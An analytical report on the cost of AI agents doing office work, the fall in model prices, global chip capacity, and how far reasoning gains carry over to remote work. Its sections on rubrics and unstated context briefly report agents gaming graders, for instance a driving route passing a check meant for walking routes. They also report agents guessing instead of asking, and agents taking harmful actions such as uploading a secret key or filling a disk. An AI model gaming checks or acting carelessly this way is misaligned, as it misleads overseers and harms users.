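For simple office tasks, the model itself now costs very little. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of them, compared with 43% for the best agent of 2024, at an average cost of 35.5 cents per task. A person paid $30 an hour earns that much in about 43 seconds.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as successful, completing 95.5% of the tasks at 7.6 cents each. It took a harmful action, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 2.9% of tasks, compared with 1.9% for Fable 5. Over 100 tasks, Fable 5 would cost $27.90 more, complete about two more tasks and cause one fewer harmful action. Gemini is the better buy if the tasks take a person five minutes each and a misdirected email would only be embarrassing, but Fable 5 probably is if the email might contain a client's medical records.

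More demanding work costs more, partly because the model has to discard some of its output. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write tasks for training other models, and divided each agent's total bill by the number of usable tasks. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Even the highest figure would buy less than 14 minutes of work from Ord's software engineer. But these figures exclude the cost of judging the tasks and of the runs the agents used to adjust the tasks' difficulty. The agents Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced work of almost the same quality, but one cost 2.3 times as much as the other.

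Prices can differ greatly between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis. An ordinary run with GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, about 150 times as much as one with an open-weight GLM model, which cost 5.5 cents. Using several cooperating agents instead of one multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4, depending on how the models tended to work. A company can therefore reduce the cost of AI relative to a worker more by choosing a cheaper model than by waiting a year for prices to fall, provided the cheaper model is good enough.

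The cost of a task is also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in programming tasks varied widely, even between runs of the same agent, and that runs with more tokens did not have higher success rates. This is consistent with the finding that larger budgets raise scores, since a run may be long because the agent is stuck. Much of the cost comes from rereading, because an agent usually processes everything it has seen on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten turns and about 5 million over a hundred. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it, so a stuck agent can still become expensive quickly.

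None of these tests measured what people would charge for the same tasks. METR (2026) compared people and agents directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The aim was to find the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. An agent would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget, but less on a larger one.

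METR interviewed two leading contestants and concluded that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents try to improve an already highly tuned version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, while the human effort behind the whole contest was worth an estimated $250,000.

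In this case, spending more on the agents would have helped little, because they soon ran out of improvements they could find. Cheaper tokens would not have changed the result much either, because experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. METR did not test the newest models of the time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and it thinks its software made the agents run experiments wastefully. Tuning a training program is also very different from ordinary office work. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that costs 3% as much as a person on a two-hour task will still cost 3% as much on a two-month project.

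### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord, in February 2026, was that a model that is too expensive when it first learns to do a job may become affordable later. Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so his comparison could not show how quickly the same performance became cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If an AI system could build a complicated piece of software for $50,000 today, at the faster rate the price would fall to $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

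Its example was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate with much more data. It combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best result costs ten times as much. A company's bills will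 therefore rise if it always wants the best model, and fall sharply if it is satisfied with last year's performance.

Ord still has a good point about timing. The first model able to do a job may cost too much to be practical until the price falls. The length of that wait depends on how fast prices fall, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

Prices fall fastest for abilities that are still new. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Their estimate is uncertain for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems and the closest of their three benchmarks to paid work. The central estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but with so few models, the 90% confidence interval ran from a price rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall.

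In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each level. Zhu collected about 21,000 list prices, estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and calculated how prices changed for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The table shows how long prices would take to fall to a tenth at each rate.

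| Estimate | Annual fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

An employer deciding whether to automate a job can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, so the faster estimates are more relevant to its decision. Zhu's rate also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example. But Zhu found good reasons not to extend the faster rates far into the future. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when companies introduced several cheap and capable models, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

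Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but concluded that the data were too limited to establish a decline once quality is taken into account. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu says the data cannot test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

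### How much of the fall would survive a plateau?

Companies rarely cut a model's price after releasing it. Zhu found that list prices for existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement in value for money came from new models that offered more for a similar price. If pretraining stopped producing better models, some of that improvement might stop too.

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in price into the effects of cheaper hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. They estimate the effect of competition by comparing the market with open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much because anyone can run them. The table shows the results of applying this method to their published rates, and the factors in each column multiply to give the total.

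| | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total annual fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Hardware would keep getting cheaper whether or not base models improved. Competition might increase for a while, because rivals could catch up with a leader whose base models had stopped improving. But competition can't reduce prices forever, since companies eventually have to cover their costs.

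The algorithms are harder to judge, because Gundlach and colleagues count everything that reduces the computation needed for a given score as an algorithmic advance. Some of these advances don't involve pretraining. Better software can serve more customers from the same chips, and developers can use later training to shorten a model's chain of thought, as Anthropic apparently did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could handle had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of capacity was handling about 1.8 times as much work, which gives a rough idea of the gain from better software.

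Combined with the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware prices, that reduces the cost about 2.5-fold a year without any progress in pretraining. This is a rough figure based on a single year, and faster memory in newer chips may account for some of the reduction. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about two and a half years.

A company with a frozen base model would also continue to distil its best reasoning model into smaller ones, at least for a time. But each new generation of small models would be distilled from much the same teacher model, and there is probably a size below which a model can't work well as a general agent. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in prices may not carry over to real work. The addition experiment by Laber and colleagues is consistent with this warning,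 since the smallest distilled models failed on much shorter lists than the largest.

The savings most at risk come from pretraining itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that part of the fall in prices comes from the trade-off described earlier, in which developers use more training compute to reduce inference compute. They do this partly by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. The paper cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten.

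Whether this could continue would depend on why pretraining had stopped improving. If companies had run out of good text, they would have little new material for overtraining small models. If the largest models had become too expensive to build or serve, companies could keep improving small models until they matched the largest ones, and the price of existing abilities would keep falling quickly.

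If pretraining plateaued, new abilities would also require more reasoning. By the earlier estimates, replacing one missing generation of pretraining takes 200 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. A model that initially cost 3% as much as a person would then cost 6 to 30 times as much as the person. If prices fell 2.5-fold a year from there, the two would cost the same after about two to four years, or after about one to two years if prices fell fivefold a year. Companies would have to wait longer to save money, because they would still have to pay for checking and failed attempts. The calculation also assumes that longer reasoning can replace the missing generation, which may not be true for tasks where the model gets little feedback on its work.

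## Are there enough chips to do remote work this way?

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips could probably do as much work as 50 to 100 million people, if the models were capable enough and companies used the chips for little else. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, puts the number of knowledge workers worldwide at roughly a billion. Reasoning models could therefore change office work despite a shortage of chips, but they could not take over most of it at once.

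### Why a cheap task can become an expensive job

A company that gives one task to a model hardly affects the supply of chips, but if millions of companies hand over whole jobs to models, they compete for the same chips and push up the price.

Suppose running a model for an hour's worth of office work costs $2, and there are enough chips to replace 10 million workers. If employers want to replace 100 million workers at that price, the seller can raise it until demand falls to 10 million. Firms replacing engineers who cost $120 an hour would outbid firms replacing clerks who cost $20, and the price might settle at $60. Firms would then save money by replacing engineers, but not clerks. The ratio of a model's running cost to a worker's wage on a single task is therefore a poor guide to the price when every other employer wants to automate too.

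High prices would also pay for more chips, so the shortage should eventually ease. In the meantime, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that the largest models will still serve the most productive uses, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Work that a small model does well enough would be less affected by the shortage.

### How many workers the chips could replace

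A simple formula gives the number of people whose work the chips could match at any moment:

workers supported = chips × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 / tokens used per hour of human work

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at the end of 2025. It then estimated how fast those chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5, and adjusted its estimates to fit real tests.

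The speed depends heavily on how much text is in the model's context window. To write a token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about everything in the user's context window. Hundreds of users served at once can share each fetch of the weights, but the chips must fetch each user's stored data separately. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the stored data takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a user with 8,000 tokens of context and about 4.5 gigabytes for one with 128,000. The computation needed to read the input also grows faster than the input's length.

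The number of tokens needed to replace an hour of human work is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour. The table combines these figures and treats all of them as output tokens.

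| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens written per second per chip | 147 | 1,765 | 5,882 |
| Tokens written per hour of human work | 1 million | 360,000 | 100,000 |
| Workers supported | 1.8 million | 60 million | 720 million |
| Workers supported with ten times the reasoning | 180,000 | 6 million | 72 million |

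The low case is probably too pessimistic about agents. Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn, which assumes that the model processes its whole input from scratch each time. Most of an agent's input is text it has already processed, and the chips can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the earlier results. However, SemiAnalysis points out that in long conversations these stored results take up a lot of the chips' memory.

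Several other assumptions matter for all three cases:

- **Date.** The chips are those of late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens they can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, which multiplies the result by 3.4 for late 2026.
- **Other chips.** The two Nvidia systems made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, but probably more than half of its capacity for running agents. Counting the rest would less than double the result.
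- **Research.** The table gives every chip to customers. If developers keep half for research and training, the result halves.
- **Model size.** GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit margin and that Kimi's price is close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then need about 3.75 times as much computing capacity per token, and the result would fall by the same factor.

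These adjustments nearly cancel out and leave the middle case at a little over 50 million workers. Chips can also run all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which could raise the number about fourfold if the work can wait until night. But providers need spare capacity for busy periods, and 01.me assumes that they use only half of their capacity. Together, these last two adjustments roughly double the estimate.

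Milkweed reaches a similar answer by a different method. It assumes that half an hour on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, replaces an hour of expert work, and concludes that the chips of late 2024 could replace 8 million people. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the figure for late 2026 would be about 90 million. Epoch AI estimated 7 million for OpenAI alone in 2025, but its 90% range ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

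All these figures apply only to tasks the models can do. They also don't account for the chips already being used for chatbots, search summaries and programming agents.

### Ten times the reasoning

If a task takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips support a tenth as many workers, as the last row of the table shows. That assumes the extra tokens come from separate attempts or separate agents. If they come from one much longer chain of thought, the context is also longer, so each chip produces fewer tokens per second. Moving from the middle case's context length to the low case's would cut output another twelvefold. Together, the two reductions would take the 60 million workers down to 500,000.

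If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would take nearly two years to make up for a tenfold increase in reasoning, even if the number of jobs automated stayed the same. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new chip sales are growing, it would take two and a half years.

An increase of this size may already be happening in AI research. Tunguz, an investor, writes that OpenAI's spending on compute rose 40-fold while the hours of work it bought only tripled, so each hour cost about 13 times as much. Some of that increase may be waste, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of the researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, which is faster than chip supply could grow for long.

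### Supply in late 2026

Chip supply is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index by which an Nvidia GB300 chip can do eight times as much agent work as an H200 from the previous generation. The index leaves out software, so the 1.8-fold gain per unit of computing power, which this report used earlier as a rough measure of better software, comes from hardware. In a test with a real model, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

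Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold per chip over the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is already less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

Money does not yet seem to be the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest data-centre companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found this investment on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them rely more on borrowing and reserves. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly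 $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Memory and electricity are harder to increase quickly. Heffernan's *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (2026), an investor's commentary, lists high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins it to the processor, transformers and grid connections as the main constraints, but doesn't measure which matters most. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to making more AI chips in China, where US export controls restrict supply. As for electricity, OpenAI's computing capacity alone rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic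 has agreed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

The shortage affected customers in spring 2026. Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes heavy users who reached their usage limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around peak hours. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) adds that Anthropic had frequent outages and accidentally made its programming agent worse at least three times while trying to free up capacity. Anthropic then rented Colossus 1, a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company had built, and doubled some usage limits, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*.

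Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. The comparison is rough because the token counts mix large and small models and include uses that need little compute, such as search summaries. Its calculation for software engineers is more relevant to remote work. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With very long contexts, the 3.4 million chips could produce only about 500 million. One occupation could therefore use up the supply even if AI only assisted its workers and did not replace them.

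In November, Epoch AI still said that demand for chips exceeded supply. But OpenAI's price cut for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to explain if there is a severe shortage, unless the new model needs much less computing capacity to run.

### How developers divide their chips

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. That total includes salaries, so training took a larger share of compute than of total costs.

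A pretraining plateau would free some chips to serve customers, but fewer than the market adds in a normal year. If a developer split its chips evenly between serving customers and research and training, stopping all research and training would only double the number of workers it could replace. Ending just the largest pretraining runs would free far fewer chips. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs, and a developer with a frozen base model would want to use the freed chips for RL.

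AI companies could also get more chips by renting them from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If replacing office workers became profitable enough, AI companies could outbid some of the other users, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 illustrates. Renting could add chips faster than building data centres, but only until the other users had given up all they could spare.

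### Few copies at first

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the number in the millions. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this number largely determines how strongly a new model affects the world on its first day. If inference took a hundred times as much compute, as in the earlier example, the developer could run 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed.

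Ord expects this to lessen the impact of the first systems that can do a person's job. If they cost much less than people, their owners could make a large profit immediately and spend it on chips to run more copies. If they cost more than people at first, there would be no such profit to reinvest. Policymakers and safety researchers might then have time to study the systems before they changed the economy.

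If longer reasoning had to replace one missing generation of pretraining, it would take 200 to 1,000 times as much inference, by the earlier estimates. That would reduce the adjusted middle case from about 50 million workers to between 50,000 and 250,000. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, returning to 50 million would take about 4.3 to 5.6 years. Better software or shorter chains of thought would shorten that time.

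Recent history suggests that such a gap can close. The world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between the beginning of 2022 and mid-2026, according to Second Thoughts. But that growth began with a large chip industry that could switch from making graphics chips for video games to making AI chips, and it can't repeat that switch.

Ord also notes that customers can use 1,000 times the usual amount of reasoning on a hard problem and nothing extra on an easy one. If only one task in 100 needs 1,000 times as much compute, the average compute per task rises about elevenfold, and the number of workers supported falls by the same factor. The slow start that Ord describes would then mainly affect jobs that consist of hard problems.

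Even a small number of copies could have large effects if developers used them for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, so enough chips to run 50,000 AI workers could multiply their research workforce while barely affecting the wider labour market. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older and much more aggressive projection, predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its compute. It assumes that AI systems will have made AI much more efficient to run by then, whereas Ord's argument concerns the period before such improvements.

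## Do gains in reasoning carry over to ordinary remote work?

Gains in reasoning have carried over to office work, but later and less completely than to mathematics. By autumn 2026, the best model had a nearly perfect score on one of the hardest mathematics tests, while the best agents completed in full at most about 40% of long computer tasks.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett predicted this kind of gap in an early 2025 article on reasoning models for Epoch AI. He expected these models to surpass people at what he called pure reasoning tasks, where the pretraining data contains a lot of information about how to do the task and a program or a reliable second language model can easily check the result.

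RL requires both conditions because a model needs some successes to learn from and a great many graded attempts. Mathematics meets both, since mathematicians have published enormous numbers of proofs and software can check new ones.

Video editing can be done entirely on a computer, but it is hard for a model to learn from written material or by trial and error. Online instructions can teach a model which menu trims a clip. But much of an editor's skill lies in seeing that a cut comes slightly too late or that a movement looks wrong, and editors rarely write down how they do this. Trial and error is difficult because somebody has to watch each version. If a developer wanted 100,000 graded attempts at a five-minute video, people would have to watch more than 8,000 hours of footage. Because each grade would cover a whole video, the model would also learn little about each of the many decisions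 in it.

Barnett thought that most paid work resembles video editing in this respect. But he found it plausible that reasoning models would greatly improve legal writing and financial modelling, because good work in these fields is easy to recognise even when nobody can prove it correct. The amount of remote work his argument excludes therefore depends on how well models can judge quality, which can change.

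### His forecasts and the results of 2026

Barnett estimated a chance of about 3 in 5 that AI would surpass top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. By his standard, an AI given an arbitrary mathematical statement and 30 days would have to find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician given the same time.

His forecast hasn't come true yet, but it looks more likely than it did in 2025. In April 2025, o4-mini solved roughly 27% of a set of FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI's models had also begun to produce new results on open problems. But a program grades FrontierMath answers by comparing them with known solutions, so a model can score well without writing a valid proof, and nobody has held the 30-day contest. Reasoning alone doesn't explain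 the progress, since Pachocki attributes OpenAI's breakthrough in mathematics to a better base model.

Barnett expected agents that could reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later than good reasoning models. Agents now seem close to reliable on the original OSWorld, a test with tasks that take a person about two minutes. Dong (2026) reports in *OSWorld-Pro* that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

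In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the records and ask the user about it before submitting.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and researchers report results in two ways. The partial score is the average share of available credit that the agent earns. Full completion is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts full completion, while companies often advertise the partial score, which is far higher. The table combines results from *OSWorld 2.0*, from a compilation by the software company Steel.dev, and from Anthropic, as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

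| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's creators |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
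| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on part of the benchmark |

The test conditions differ too much for a strict ranking. Claude Opus 5's full-completion rate is 8 percentage points higher in Anthropic's test than in Snorkel AI's. If the same difference applied to Fable 5.1, it would complete about a third of the tasks under Snorkel AI's conditions.

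Fable 5.1's partial score doesn't mean it does 78% of an office worker's job. On the tasks it failed to complete, it earned about 62% of the credit on average, and someone would have to find out which parts were wrong. Its failures were also unevenly spread, as agents finish some tasks perfectly and go badly wrong on others. If an agent instead had a 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than one task in 800.

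Barnett was therefore right that mathematics would come first. He also doubted that reasoning models would automate AI research end to end within a few years, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 rates the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Computer use has nevertheless improved quickly. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, compared with 17.1% for Fable 5, according to the website claudefa.st.

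His explanation accounts for only part of the lag. Programs determine almost 90% of the score on OSWorld 2.0, so agents are failing at tasks that a computer can mostly check. The agents generally clicked and coded well, but they forgot constraints, overlooked information that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Some obstacles to automating office work would therefore remain even if developers could grade every task automatically.

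### Work with no clear right answer

When a program can't mark work as right or wrong, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a second model checks one by one. If a marketing plan meets 14 of 20 criteria, its reward is 0.7, and RL then proceeds as it does in mathematics.

OpenAI now grades its models on everyday tasks, such as budgeting and finding an apartment, with rubrics that users wrote. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed about 4,000 people, and a group of about 100 then wrote tasks and criteria. These writers had to show that they knew what a good result looked like. For instance, someone who proposed a financial planning task was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% on this test, and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later,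 scored 80%.

Rubric scores on loosely defined work can improve fast. But a rubric leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of, and RL will train the model to exploit the omission. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that calls for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the waypoints, an agent can earn full credit for a driving route. A rubric for a marketing plan can leave out far more, and Mazeika and colleagues ran into the same problem with design work.

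A model can also score well on average while producing work that no client would accept. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* reported that on a set of legal tasks, Claude Mythos 5 met 92% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 17% of tasks. Some of the missed criteria were probably minor, but an invented court case would ruin an otherwise excellent memo. Another legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that its new model passes that test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

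Developers also need to check whether the judging model agrees with people, which takes a lot of human labour. For OSWorld-Pro, Dong used model judges to grade more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and the project used over 67,000 human annotations, or roughly 200 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% under this closer grading.

Longer reasoning alone does little to solve this problem. A model can reread its draft and correct obvious faults, but it needs an accurate standard for what makes a draft good. HealthBench may be an example, since extra tokens stopped helping there within the usual budget. RL on new tasks helps more, as long as the judge can recognise good work. RL will probably help earlier in law and accounting, where professionals agree about many faults, than in design or video editing.

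### Learning on the job

An employee who formats a client's report wrongly needs to be corrected only once. A language model is trained before it starts work, and its weights normally don't change while it works for a client. What it learns during a project goes into its context window and is lost afterwards unless the scaffold saves it. Barnett listed long-term memory among the breakthroughs AI would still need before it could do all valuable work.

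An agent can work around this by recording the client's preferences in a file and reading the file before the next job. Such notes may be enough for facts and simple rules, but they work less well for skills like the video editor's, which are as hard to write down as they are to find in pretraining data.

Unlike an employee's memory, notes cost money each time the agent uses them. An agent that processes 50,000 tokens of notes on each of 200 turns in a day processes 10 million tokens, which would cost $80 at the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Discounts for recently processed text would reduce this considerably, but the cost would still grow as the agent accumulates notes.

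The company could also train the model on its own work. But a model learns so little from each graded attempt in RL that the hundred reports an employee might write in a year would hardly change it. A comment such as "never round the tax figures" contains much more information than a grade, but ordinary RL on final results can't use the wording of the comment.

Most tests don't measure learning on the job. Every task in OSWorld 2.0 starts from a prepared workspace, so the results don't show whether an agent would handle its fiftieth expense claim better than its first. METR's comparison with newly hired contractors also leaves out how much more useful a contractor becomes after a year.

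Longer reasoning doesn't ease this limit because it can't recover information the model never stored. RL could teach agents to take better notes and consult them at the right time, but even good notes fall well short of a year's experience. Of the obstacles in this debate, this seems the most likely to need a new method.

### Unstated context

Instructions at work leave out a great deal. Someone told to "send Maria the latest figures" has to know which Maria, which figures and whether a draft counts. An agent has to find out these details, which colleagues know from working together.

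In 43 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the agent needs information that is hidden or unstated. The OSWorld 2.0 paper examined runs by three models to see whether the agent reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. All three models were weak at recovering missing information, tracking many items, reconciling conflicting sources and noticing that the situation had changed. In tasks that required clarification, agents could ask a simulated user, but they often guessed instead.

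People at work also follow many rules that nobody has told them, and AI agents sometimes break these rules. One agent uploaded a software project but included a file with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes free and went ahead with a 372-megabyte download, which filled the disk.

More reasoning may help an agent notice that something is missing or dangerous, but it can't supply a fact the agent has never seen. If the fact is in an old email, the agent needs access to the mailbox and has to think to search it. If only a colleague knows it, the agent has to ask.

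RL can teach both habits, because developers can build training tasks the way XLANG Lab built its test, with realistic mailboxes, old records and a simulated user. OpenAI's everyday tasks give some reason for optimism. Users wrote down the personal background the model would need, and with it GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% on the task of finding a kindergarten after a move. Part of the remaining difficulty lies with employers, who have to decide how many confidential records to open to an AI system.

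### Reliability over long tasks

An agent can do each part of a job well and still fail the whole job. In May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a very simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

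p = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, the model predicts that it will succeed at about 80% of 20-minute tasks. An hour contains three 20-minute stretches, and the agent has to get through all of them, so its chance for the hour is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 50%. A two-hour task contains two one-hour stretches, so the predicted success rate is 25%. At four hours, it is about 6%.

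On this model, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The agent in the example would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds or less. Time horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of any given length about four years after reaching 50%.

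A constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks are like the earlier ten-step project, in which every step has to succeed and nobody corrects mistakes. The constant-rate model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts an 80% horizon 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 25% (15 minutes compared with 59). Across AI models, it was roughly 20%, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper.

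Human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a later analysis of METR's data, which used a more flexible curve with one extra number, k. It can be written as

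p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

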